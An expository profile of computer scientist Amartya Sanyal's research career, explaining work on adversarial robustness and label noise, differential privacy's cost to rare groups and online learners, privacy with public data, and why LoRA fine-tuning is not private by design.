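# Amartya Sanyal: a research career from Oxford to the University of Copenhagen

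## Doctoral work at Oxford, to 2021

Amartya Sanyal is a computer scientist who works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether learning systems are private, robust and fair as well as accurate. Sanyal is an assistant professor in the Machine Learning Section of the computer science department at the University of Copenhagen, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's page *Amartya Sanyal*. Most of Sanyal's research combines theorems with experiments. Much of it studies how much accuracy a learning algorithm must give up, or how much more data it needs, to gain privacy, robustness or fairness, and whether gaining one of these harms another.

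The posts, in order:

- Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur: undergraduate degree in computer science, before Oxford
- University of Oxford: doctorate, under way by June 2018 and finished in 2021
- ETH Zurich AI Center: postdoctoral fellow, from 2021
- Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen: postdoctoral fellow, until 2024
- University of Copenhagen: tenure-track assistant professor, from 2024

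### Basic terms

A model is adversarially robust if its predictions stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Ordinary image classifiers are far from robust. Sanyal's doctoral thesis, *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), cites an early demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Tiny, carefully chosen distortions of the images raised a network's error from 2.1% to 100%.

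Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in training data, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, so an interpolating classifier trained on that photograph will output "dog" for it.

Differential privacy is a guarantee that an algorithm's output distribution barely changes when one person's data is added or removed. Formally, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's data and any set E of possible outputs,

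Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

A small ε keeps the two distributions close, and δ is a small additive slack. Algorithms usually meet the condition by adding random noise, and the amount they need depends on sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change when one data point changes. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1, and adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε meets the condition with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, the published figure is off by about 10 on average, and one patient's presence makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it obscures a count of 4.

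Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or chosen knowledge, no longer influences it. Suppose a company has trained a face classifier on a million portraits, and one person withdraws consent for twenty of them. Retraining from scratch on the other 999,980 would remove the influence of those twenty, but it would take about as much computation as the original training. Unlearning methods aim for the same result, or something close to it, with less computation. Sanyal's doctorate was mostly about robustness and noise, and the work on unlearning and differential privacy came later.

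### Supervisors, funding and collaborators

Sanyal did a doctorate at St Hugh's College, supervised by Varun Kanade in Computer Science and Philip Torr in Engineering Science. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, funded it through a studentship. Sanyal left on 19 July 2021, according to the University of Oxford's page *Amartya Sanyal*.

In the acknowledgements, Sanyal credits Kanade with teaching computational learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from how much data, and a habit of reducing a problem to its fundamental question. Sanyal credits Torr with bringing energy, enthusiasm for new topics and a view of the bigger picture. Both let Sanyal choose the questions, most of which, by Sanyal's account, failed. Together they trained Sanyal in both theory and practice, and the papers reflect this, tending to combine a theorem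 with image-classification experiments. Torr also co-authored later work with Sanyal, including papers on unlearning.

The third figure is Puneet Dokania, who worked both in Torr's department and at the company Five AI. Sanyal calls Dokania "my longest and closest research collaborator" and says Dokania spent three years listening to odd ideas and rewriting drafts. Dokania co-authored the papers behind four of the five research chapters. Sanyal was the only student author on the papers behind a different, overlapping set of four chapters.

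### The thesis as one argument

According to Sanyal, deep learning became accurate partly because researchers kept finding structure in problems and building it into their methods. Convolutional layers, for instance, exploit the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. Sanyal proposes to improve reliability in the same way, by finding a cause of the unreliability, finding a structure in the data or the network that bears on it, and building an algorithm around that structure that is efficient enough for people to use.

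The chapters follow this pattern to varying degrees. For networks that memorise noise, the structure is a property of their weight matrices called stable rank, and the algorithm lowers it. For overconfident networks, the cause is the usual training loss, and the remedy is a different loss. Two chapters address adversarial vulnerability. The first identifies causes but offers no defence, and the second gives an algorithm that pushes the network's internal representations into fewer dimensions, which raised robustness in Sanyal's experiments without lowering accuracy. The work on encrypted data fits the pattern least well, because the obstacle there is the amount of computation cryptography requires, which has little to do with how networks learn.

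Sanyal worked on the last of these problems first. In *TAPAS*, Sanyal, Kusner and colleagues (2018) consider a client who wants a prediction from a company's model without showing the company the data, perhaps a medical record. Fully homomorphic encryption permits this in principle. The client encrypts the record, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and only the client can read the answer, but the computation is slow. To speed it up, they paired an encryption scheme that handles single binary operations quickly with binary neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so that multiplication becomes a logic gate and addition becomes counting. Some algebra ensures that the server never sums more than half the inputs to any unit. With 16 processors, one prediction took 3.5 seconds on a small tumour dataset and 37 hours on an MNIST digit, down from 65 hours without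 the algebra. They estimated that the digit would take 147 seconds if every output in a layer had its own machine. Accuracy on MNIST was 98.6%, against 99.8% for the best ordinary network, but on a face dataset it fell from 94.2% to 89.1%. The encryption hides the client's query from the server but, unlike differential privacy, does not limit what a model leaks about its training data.

In *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) tried to reduce memorisation. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix strongly stretches its input. They derived the unique closest matrix to a given one with a chosen lower stable rank. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer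 network trained with the method reached about 73% test accuracy, against 72.4% with standard training. The method also made networks less able to fit random labels.

A larger team did the work on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed that the usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding extra confidence on examples that a network already classifies correctly. They replaced it with focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, which weakens that reward as the probability p of the correct class rises. Jishnu Mukhoti and Viveka Kulharia did most of the experiments, and Sanyal reports working on the theoretical and conceptual part.

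### How benign is benign overfitting?

Large neural networks often fit wrong labels in their training data and still perform well on new data, which researchers named benign overfitting. Statisticians have traditionally treated fitting noise as a fault because they expected it to make a model perform worse on new data. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, the central paper of the doctorate, Sanyal, Dokania, Kanade and Torr (2020) asked whether such overfitting is still benign when someone is trying to fool the model.

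It compares two kinds of error. The natural error of a classifier f is the probability that f gets a fresh example (x, y) wrong, P[f(x) ≠ y]. The adversarial error at radius γ is the probability that there is a point z within distance γ of x with f(z) ≠ y.

The theorem rests on assumptions about how the data lie in space. Suppose there are N small balls of radius ρ, possibly overlapping, which together hold at least a share c₁ of the probability, and suppose each ball holds at least c₂/N. All the points inside any one ball have the same true class. Now draw m training examples independently, flip each label independently with probability η, and take any classifier whatever that fits the resulting labels exactly. If

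m ≥ (N / (η c₂)) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier's adversarial error at radius 2ρ is at least c₁.

A single draw lands in a given ball and gets a flipped label with probability at least ηc₂/N. After m draws, the chance that a given ball still contains no mislabelled example is at most exp(−ηc₂m/N), which is at most δ/N under the condition on m. Summing over all N balls, the chance that any of them contains no mislabelled example is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training point, and the classifier is wrong there because it interpolates the training data. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ lie within 2ρ of each other, so an adversary can move a test point in any of the balls onto the mislabelled point in that ball.

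The natural error can stay low under this argument. Suppose a classifier agrees with the truth everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. If the data are continuous, a fresh example lands exactly on one of those points with probability zero, so the natural error is zero while the adversarial error is at least c₁. No one would train such an extreme classifier. But Sanyal points out in the thesis that a smoother function would do worse, even though smoothness normally counts as protection against such attacks, because it spreads the wrong answer over the neighbourhood of each mislabelled point.

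Suppose there are N = 10 balls, each holding a tenth of the data, so that c₁ = c₂ = 1. Suppose also that 1% of labels are wrong and δ = 0.05. The formula gives a required sample of 1,000 × ln 200, or about 5,300 training examples, of which about 53 will have wrong labels. With probability at least 95%, those 53 mistakes leave every test point open to attack. Cutting the noise rate to 0.1% raises the required sample to about 53,000, which again contains about 53 mistakes. The vulnerability here depends on the number of wrong labels rather than their share of the dataset, so adding more data does not dilute a few errors.

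The result weakens as N, the number of balls needed to cover the data, grows. With 10,000 balls instead of 10, the same calculation gives about 12 million examples, and natural images may well need far more than 10,000 balls. The theorem is therefore useful only for tightly clustered data. The classes must also be well separated, since otherwise a step of 2ρ could carry a point into another class and no classifier could be robust. Earlier authors had used distributions where this happens to argue that accuracy and robustness may unavoidably conflict. Sanyal and colleagues set those cases aside because people recognise objects robustly, so a robust classifier for images presumably exists.

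Their first experiment closely follows the theory. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to the two, and flipped a share of the labels. With very little pixel noise, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise the flipped labels and adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, the examples differed enough for the network to fit every label. At one noise level, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of flipping rates while adversarial error climbed steeply. The successful attacks clustered around mislabelled training points of the opposite class, as the proof predicts. Early in training, when the network had fitted the clean examples but not yet the mislabelled ones, far fewer attacks succeeded. This gives a reason why stopping training early, which others had already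 used as a defence, might work.

On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose sharply with label noise, while natural error grew much more slowly. For the thesis, Sanyal repeated the test with three standard architectures on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the same pattern.

If memorised noise causes vulnerability, training methods that produce robust models should memorise less of it. To test this, Sanyal and his co-authors assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained two networks. The ordinary one reached 100% training accuracy. The other, trained on adversarially perturbed images, misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which came from the randomised 15%. Since that 15% amounts to 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, the robust network must still have fitted most of the random labels.

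Leaving examples out also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. A 50-layer network with ordinary training correctly classified 95.25% of the unperturbed CIFAR10 test set. Training against perturbations of size 0.25 reduced that to 92.77%, and perturbations of size 1.0 reduced it to 81.62%. Accuracy on the training images also fell, from almost 100% to about 86% at the largest size.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to rare examples. A training algorithm can't easily distinguish an unusual dog with the correct label from a cat mislabelled "dog", because both are isolated points whose labels differ from those around them. Robust training fits neither, so the model misclassifies the unusual dogs in the test set. In support of this explanation, they found that the training images which the robust model got wrong and the ordinary model got right were disproportionately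 ones that a model can classify correctly only if it has seen them.

Sanyal and his co-authors propose two causes of adversarial error: label noise and the representation, meaning the features in which a model describes its input. An example on the number line combines the two. The data sit in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true class depends on a hidden rule about the binary digits of the nearest whole number. Some of the labels are then flipped. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit the flipped labels, so it follows the majority in each interval. It has some training error, but zero natural error and zero adversarial error for any perturbation below 1/4. A learner that may use any collection of intervals can fit each mislabelled point separately. Its training error and natural error are zero, but its adversarial error is at least 10%. The construction is artificial,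 but Sanyal and his co-authors also found a practical counterpart on CIFAR100, where classes come in groups. A network trained to tell apart the fine classes, with its outputs then summed into groups, had lower adversarial error at every perturbation size tested than one trained on the groups directly.

Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable to adversarial examples than memorised label noise can explain, and that cleaning the labels would not be enough. Their result also led them to warn about data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Someone who inserts wrong labels into a dataset could make the trained model easy to attack without changing its test accuracy, the number its owner is most likely to check.

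Later work supports the central finding. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a theoretical study by other researchers, also finds that benign overfitting of noise greatly inflates adversarial risk, even when the true function is itself robust. The assumption that labels flip at random has less support as a description of real datasets. Daniel Paleka and Sanyal strengthened the theorem in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), but found that human labellers' mistakes do less damage than random flips at the same rate.

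## Postdoctoral work in Zurich and Tübingen, 2021 to 2024

After Oxford, Sanyal held two postdoctoral fellowships. The first began in 2021 at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, where Sanyal worked closely with Fanny Yang, a professor at ETH. The second was with Bernhard Schölkopf in the Empirical Inference group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. It had begun by June 2023, when a paper listed Sanyal at both institutions, and lasted until Sanyal moved to Copenhagen in 2024. The Tübingen institute now lists Sanyal as a collaborator.

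Sanyal's collaboration with Yaxi Hu links the two posts. Hu was in ETH's mathematics department when she and Sanyal published their first joint paper in 2022, and later became a doctoral student of both Schölkopf and Yang. Hu co-wrote three of the papers below.

During the doctorate, Sanyal mostly looked for methods to reduce known faults in deep networks. In the postdoctoral papers, Sanyal more often proved that no method can avoid a certain drawback. The change was one of emphasis, as Sanyal also continued to work on deep networks. The computer science bibliography dblp lists papers from 2022 and 2023 on adversarial training of these networks, written with Torr, Dokania and others. Sanyal's work on unlearning also began in these years.

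### Label noise without the old assumptions

Sanyal's doctoral theorem on label noise applied only to data in dense balls, each containing a single class. Sanyal and Daniel Paleka, also at ETH, called these assumptions extremely strong and doubted that real image datasets meet them. They removed both assumptions in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*.

Choose any closed and bounded region C of the input space. Let μ(C) be the share of the data that falls in it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. The noise rate is η, as before. If the number of training examples satisfies

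m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at radius ρ.

The quarter can be derived by dividing the region into N pieces, each inside one ball. Keeping only the points of the more common true class in each piece leaves at least half of the region's data. Dropping the pieces with too little data to be likely to receive a mislabelled example removes at most another quarter of the region's data, so at least a quarter remains. The argument from Sanyal's doctoral work then applies to each remaining piece.

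The new theorem is more general, but its bound is weaker. In the earlier ten-ball example, it needs about 48,000 training examples instead of 5,300, and it guarantees an adversarial error of at least 25% instead of 100%. But C can be any region. If a fifth of the data sits in one small ball, about 15,000 examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%, however widely the rest is scattered.

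For images, the bound is far too weak to explain what happens in practice. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimated that the theorem would need some 10^784 examples for MNIST, because covering the whole space of images takes so many balls, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that the theorem can't be much improved in general, because for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and stay robust. The explanation must therefore lie in the structure of real images or in the kinds of function that networks tend to learn. They gave an example in which such a tendency makes the damage much worse.

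### Why private learning fails rare groups

Sanyal's work on privacy in this period began with fairness. Real datasets often contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes such as hair colour, many combinations of attributes occur in only one training image. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) built a simple model of such data. A fixed number of common subgroups, each with probability 1/k, make up a share 1 − p of the data, and N rare subgroups divide the remaining share p equally. N grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so collecting more data never makes the rare subgroups well represented. Each subgroup has one correct label, which gives no information about the labels of the others. They measured unfairness by the accuracy discrepancy, which is the error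 on the rare subgroups minus the overall error.

Two datasets that differ only in the label of a subgroup with ℓ training examples differ in ℓ records. Applying the privacy guarantee ℓ times shows that, leaving δ aside, no output can be more than e^(ℓε) times as likely on one dataset as on the other. If ℓε is at most ln 2, that factor is at most 2, so a learner that gives the right label with probability q on the first dataset must give the same label, which is now wrong, with probability at least q/2 on the second. It therefore can't be right more than two-thirds of the time on both.

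At ε = 0.1, this covers every subgroup with six or fewer examples. With two equally likely labels, the learner gets each such subgroup wrong with probability at least one-sixth. The argument does not apply to a subgroup with thousands of examples, because e^(ℓε) is then enormous.

Sanyal and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to derive their main results. One concerns learners with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on subgroups they have seen more than once. For some long-tailed distributions, such a learner has an overall error below 2.5% but an accuracy discrepancy of at least 0.5, which means it fails on at least half of the rare cases. In a second theorem, they allowed some mistakes on common subgroups and showed that the lower bound on the discrepancy rises as privacy gets stricter or as rare subgroups become more numerous.

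To illustrate the problem, they use an algorithm that flips each training label with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subgroup, guessing when a subgroup has no examples. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, eight common subgroups, and 100,000 rare ones that share 20% of the data. Each common subgroup has about 10,000 examples, so the vote is almost always right. A rare subgroup almost never has more than four, so its vote is close to a coin toss.

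Privacy causes only part of that failure. Rare subgroups here average 0.2 training examples each, so about 82% of them have none, and even a learner without privacy would have to guess on those. Its error on the rare subgroups would be about 41%, compared with nearly 50% for the private algorithm. The theorems bound the whole discrepancy without isolating the part that privacy adds.

The experiments include ordinary training for comparison. On CelebA, with about 160,000 training images, Sanyal and colleagues trained a 50-layer network to predict the gender attribute. They used 11 other attributes to define 2,048 subgroups and counted those with fewer than 40 test images as rare. The discrepancy widened as privacy became stricter (lower ε) across the whole range tested. On CIFAR-10, it widened only among models with an overall accuracy of at least 75%. Below that, stricter privacy narrowed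 the discrepancy because the models were failing on common images as well. Random forests trained on about 21,000 law school records behaved similarly, with the change at about 80% accuracy. This matches a third theorem, which predicts that strict enough privacy makes a learner fairer by making it worse for everyone.

One CelebA result doesn't fit the model. Defining subgroups by a different set of 11 attributes gave a similar distribution of sizes, but private training did not produce the large discrepancy. Rarity alone therefore does not determine which subgroups private training harms. The model treats all rare subgroups alike, so it cannot explain the difference.

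### Does privacy cost an online learner more mistakes?

So far the learner has received all its data at once. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time. In each round, the learner publishes a rule for predicting labels, then sees an example with its true label, and makes a mistake if the rule gets that example wrong. Without privacy, the best learner makes at most d mistakes, however large the number of rounds T, where d, the Littlestone dimension, measures the complexity of the set of rules that might be true. Suppose that exactly one of three points has the label 1. A learner can predict 0 everywhere until it makes a mistake, which reveals which point it is, so it makes at most one mistake even over a million rounds.

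A private learner cannot react so sharply to one example. In 2021, Noah Golowich and Roi Livni published a private algorithm whose mistakes grow with log T. In *Do you pay for Privacy in Online learning?*, Ramponi and Sanyal (2022) asked whether privacy has to cause extra mistakes. They stated two opposing claims and offered a prize for proving either. They offered a wheel of Parmigiano Reggiano for a proof that, for some learnable class of rules, privacy forces extra mistakes that grow at least as fast as √T/ε, and a tub of biryani for a proof that every class learnable online is also privately learnable with a finite number of mistakes. They thought the second claim more likely. If the data are fixed in advance, Golowich and Livni's algorithm had already ruled out growth as fast as √T, but nobody knew whether the mistakes had to grow at all.

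Dmitriev, Szabó and Sanyal (2024), in *On the Growth of Mistakes in Differentially Private Online Learning*, proved that they do, for a broad class of learners. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The class contains two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another.
- The learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ ≤ ε², and the guarantee covers the whole sequence of published rules.
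- T is at most exp(1/(32δ)).
- The learner is "β-concentrated" for some β between δ and 1/10. If it sees nothing but the first input, always with the same label, then with probability at least 1 − β it predicts that label for the second input too, in every round.

Under these conditions, there is a sequence of examples, fixed in advance, on which the expected number of mistakes is at least of order log(T/β)/ε, up to logarithmic factors in ε.

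The proof works by repeated halving. The adversary fills the sequence with the uninformative first input and places one informative example at the start. If ε = ln 1.5 and we ignore δ, privacy means this change can multiply the chance that the learner later switches its prediction by at most 1.5. The adversary then keeps whichever half of the remaining rounds has the smaller chance of a switch, and places the next informative example at the start of that half. Each time, the chance falls to at most 0.75 of its previous value, so with constant probability the learner gets all the inserted examples wrong. In a million rounds, the adversary can insert about 20 examples.

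T is limited because a crude algorithm does better in very long games. The algorithm adds each example to a public list with probability δ and runs the best non-private learner on that list. It makes at most d/δ mistakes on average, however long the game lasts, and formally satisfies the definition with ε = 0, even though it publishes some people's data. So for T above the limit, the lower bound stays at order 1/δ.

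Dmitriev and colleagues defended the fourth condition by showing that Golowich and Livni's algorithm, the only general private online learner that they knew of, meets it on large classes of the one-point rules described above. Li, Wang and Ye (2024) replied in *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning* that "most DP algorithms clearly do not have such property". The criticism is fair, because a proof that privacy itself forces the mistakes has to cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Li and colleagues gave such a proof. Their bound holds for every private learner and for every class except those that contain a single rule or two opposite rules, but it needs a much smaller δ, at most ε/T. In *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) had independently proved a bound for every private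 learner on one-point rules, provided that the number of points grows with T.

Lyu (2025), in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, improved the algorithms, reducing the number of mistakes to roughly d^9.5 · log T · log(1/δ)/ε. The earlier dependence on d was doubly exponential. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) considers an adversary who chooses each example after seeing the learner's earlier rules. There too, the number of mistakes need only grow with log T when d and the privacy parameters are fixed, which rules out the √T theorem even for this stronger adversary.

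Sanyal returned to the problem alone in October 2026. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* dropped the concentration condition for values of δ well above ε/T. The adversary now picks one label at random and uses it for every informative example, so the learner cannot favour the right label before the first such example arrives. The proof then shows a limit on how much the learner's published rules can reveal about that label. The resulting bound is weaker than log T (see the last row of the table).

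| Lower bound | Learners | Classes of rules | Condition on δ | Mistakes, at least of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues | concentrated | nearly all | δ ≤ ε² and δ ≤ 1/(32 log T) | (log T)/ε |
| Cohen and colleagues | all | one-point rules on about T points | below about 1/log T | log T |
| Li and colleagues | all | nearly all | δ ≤ ε/T | d(log T)/ε |
| Sanyal (2026) | all | d ≥ 2 | δ ≤ ε² and δ ≤ 1/4 | the smaller of (d/ε)(log T)^(2/3) and d/δ |

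The 2022 question is therefore settled with respect to T for the values of δ that practitioners regard as meaningful, which are well below 1/T. Privacy causes extra mistakes, and their number grows with log T, much more slowly than √T. The best dependence on d is still unknown. A gap also remains between the lower bound and the best algorithms for δ around 1/log T. If log T grows eightfold, the lower bound grows fourfold and the algorithms' guarantee eightfold.

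The number of mistakes also depends on what the learner has to publish. Sanyal shows that if the learner releases only a prediction for the current input, instead of a complete rule in every round, the expected number of mistakes need not grow with the number of rounds T for any class of finite Littlestone dimension d. The bound is still extremely large in d, so for now the result shows only what is possible in principle.

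### Public data and unprotected pre-processing

The lower bounds assume that all the data need protection, but some data can be public. For example, some patients agree to publish their scans, though often without a diagnosis. Semi-private learning combines private labelled data with public unlabelled data. In *PILLAR*, Pinto, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the public data to reduce the noise that privacy requires.

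A network trained on public photographs turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. Training a private classifier on these lists means adding noise in all 2,048 dimensions. PILLAR first uses public images to find the principal components, the few directions in which the lists vary most. It then projects the private data onto the top k components and trains the classifier there, adding noise in only k dimensions. Finding the components doesn't reduce privacy because it uses no private images.

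The accompanying theorem assumes that a linear rule separates the two classes with a clear margin and lies mostly within the top k directions. The number of private examples needed then grows with √k instead of the square root of the full dimension. Going from 2,048 dimensions to 40 reduces that factor about sevenfold. The theorem requires ε below 1/√k, about 0.16 for k = 40, so it covers the paper's strictest experiments, at ε = 0.1, but not those at ε = 0.7.

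On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, reducing the data to 40 dimensions raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.21%. The gains were sometimes larger on images unlike the photographs used to train the network. Accuracy rose from 65% to 83% on pneumonia X-rays, but only from 75% to 77.5% on PCAM, a set of tissue images. Without privacy, the same reduction did not help and often lowered accuracy, which supports the explanation that the gain comes from avoiding noise.

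Pinto and colleagues treated 10% of each dataset as public, and the people in that part get no protection. The method seems to need far less public data, since accuracy was still 79.93% when only 1% of CIFAR-10 was public.

Without public data, an engineer might compute the principal components from the private data, project the data onto them, and run a private learner on the result. The learner's stated ε would be wrong, because it is calculated as if each person's data affected only one record, when it actually shifts the projection of every record. Filling in missing values and removing duplicates cause the same problem. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf analysed it in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, which dblp lists as an ICML 2024 paper.

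Suppose a hospital has a measurement between 0 and 1 for each of 100,000 patients and fills in the average for another 1,000. It publishes the total with noise that would give ε = 0.1 if each patient affected only one record. Changing one patient's measurement changes 1,001 records, because the average changes too. Applying the privacy guarantee once for each record would give a useless ε of about 100. But each filled-in value moves by at most 1/100,000, so together they add at most 0.01 to the sensitivity, and the true ε is 0.101. Hu and colleagues generalised this calculation by combining a bound on how far pre-processing can move the data when one record changes with a version of differential privacy whose guarantee weakens gradually as two datasets differ more.

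## The Copenhagen appointment and research group, from 2024

Sanyal moved to the University of Copenhagen in 2024 as a tenure-track assistant professor of machine learning in the computer science department, DIKU. While at ETH, Sanyal had given a talk there about how noisy, scarce and long-tailed data limit trustworthiness, according to DIKU's *DeLTA seminar by Amartya Sanyal*. Sanyal used the new title in *PhD fellowship for Trustworthy Machine Learning at University of Copenhagen*, an advertisement for a doctoral position due to begin on 1 November 2024. Sanyal was to supervise the student with Amir Yehudayoff of Copenhagen, in collaboration with Varun Kanade, Sanyal's former supervisor. Sanyal is also an affiliated assistant professor in the mathematics department.

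Two Danish foundations fund the work. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave Sanyal a Startup grant, and Villum Fonden's *Continually learning and unlearning with privacy* (2024) records a Young Investigator grant of 6,998,885 Danish kroner. The Villum project concerns models that keep learning from new data and can remove data when someone invokes the "right to be forgotten". The grant pays for two doctoral students and a postdoc over five years.

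Sanyal leads the Foundations of Responsible Machine Learning (FoRML) research group. Its doctoral students include Johanna Düngler, Carolin Heinzler and Giorgio Racca, who joined in September 2025. A fixed-term assistant professor joined in January 2026. Sanyal is also a Scholar of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

Since August 2025 Sanyal has co-directed a programme on data privacy at the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre. P1 Program's *Data Privacy in Machine Learning* sets out two themes. The first is learning algorithms with formal privacy guarantees, using differential privacy or secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. The second is the control and removal of data, including machine unlearning, so that people can withdraw or change what they contributed. The programme aims to protect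 individuals without making models much less useful, and to make Denmark a European centre for such research. Most participants are from Danish universities, including professors Rasmus Pagh of Copenhagen and Claudio Orlandi of Aarhus.

### The research questions

Shortly before the move, Sanyal described for a general audience, in *Modern Machine Learning*, the problems that arise when large models need large amounts of good data from users. Image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which raises copyright questions, and attackers can extract private text from language models. A model may also treat groups unequally because of its data, its design or its developers. Sanyal adds that this unequal treatment makes it harder to apply advanced methods to populations that had little part in developing them. Sanyal also warns of adversarial vulnerability and data poisoning.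 Developers collect training data from the web, so an attacker can poison it by buying a web domain and planting harmful examples there.

Sanyal ended with five questions:

- How can we design algorithms that are provably private, robust and fair, and can they run efficiently?
- Can one algorithm be all three at once, and what are the theoretical limits?
- How does the quality of the training data affect trustworthiness?
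- How can low-quality data improve it?
- How should we measure privacy, robustness and fairness?

Sanyal addresses the questions about data quality in *Building trustworthy ML*, a later tutorial with Alexandru Țifrea, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. They begin by noting that in real data, wrong labels are widespread and unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones. Much of the tutorial concerns another problem, the shortage of labels for the groups that a fairness method is supposed to protect. In one example, a model wrongly declares 16% of sick white patients and 27% of sick Black patients healthy. Most methods for closing such a gap require each training example's group, but people are often reluctant to disclose their ethnicity or age. On a standard income dataset with few group labels, a leading method did no better than a crude baseline that uses the unfair model's predictions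 some of the time and otherwise always predicts the same class.

Across many models and datasets, higher accuracy on familiar data tends to go with higher accuracy on data from a new source. Sanyal and Țifrea show that this relationship can reverse when a model fits random noise in the labels and the data contain many irrelevant features. Fitting the noise makes the model sensitive to those features, which may differ in data from a new source. Sanyal's doctoral work had found a similar hidden harm from fitting noise.

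### When does low-rank fine-tuning protect privacy?

Organisations often fine-tune a large public model, which means training it further on their own data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers they have to train. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has r rows. With r = 8, correcting a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

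LoRA starts from a random A. In a variant called LoRA-FA, A stays fixed and only B changes, so after T steps of size η the weights are

W_T = W₀ − η (G₁ + … + G_T) AᵀA,

where G_t is the gradient that the algorithm computes from the training data at step t. Whatever the model learns from the data therefore passes through the random matrix M = AᵀA. Differential privacy also depends on randomness, so one might hope that LoRA is private already. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) argues that it is, and offers this as the reason why LoRA models have resisted privacy attacks. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, found that the random matrix can protect a single vector but not, in general, a whole matrix, and LoRA's gradients are matrices.

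Take the vector first. Suppose the data determine a vector v of length 1, and an algorithm releases only Mv. If changing one person's record barely turns v, then Mv has almost the same distribution before and after the change, and the release is differentially private with no added noise. Hu and colleagues measure the turn by ρ, the smallest cosine of the angle between the vectors from two datasets that differ in one record. For an average over n records, scaled to length 1, they show that

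ρ ≥ 1 − 8L²/(c²n²),

provided that no record contributes a vector longer than L and the unscaled average is never shorter than c. With L = 1, c = 0.5 and 1,000 records, ρ is above 0.9999. The condition on c matters, because a single record could turn an average close to zero in any direction.

With a matrix, the same M multiplies every row, and this exposes the data. Suppose there are two rows, v₁ and v₂, and the algorithm releases y₁ = Mv₁ and y₂ = Mv₂. Because M is symmetric, v₂·y₁ must equal v₁·y₂. If an attacker knows v₁ and wants to find out whether the second row was v₂ or some other vector u, they can check which of v₂·y₁ and u·y₁ equals v₁·y₂. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1), and suppose M happens to have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then y₁ = (2, 1), y₂ = (1, 3) and v₁·y₂ = 1. Since v₂·y₁ = 1 and u·y₁ = 3, the second row was v₂. The attacker doesn't need to know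 M, and the test works with probability 1. The release therefore isn't (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1. The first step of standard LoRA has the same form, so standard LoRA isn't differentially private either.

Hu and colleagues also attacked LoRA in practice. In 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to tell whether one chosen example had been in the training data. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a case where the example was present above one where it was absent, so guessing scores 50%. The attack scored at least 99.6% at every rank from 16 to 512, and 100% from rank 128 upwards. This is compatible with earlier reports that LoRA reduces memorisation, because the attacker here is much stronger. It knows every training record but one and may choose that one to be as revealing as possible, and differential privacy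 has to protect against such an attacker. A weaker attacker might well learn less from a LoRA model than from a fully fine-tuned one, but results for particular attacks don't guarantee protection against others.

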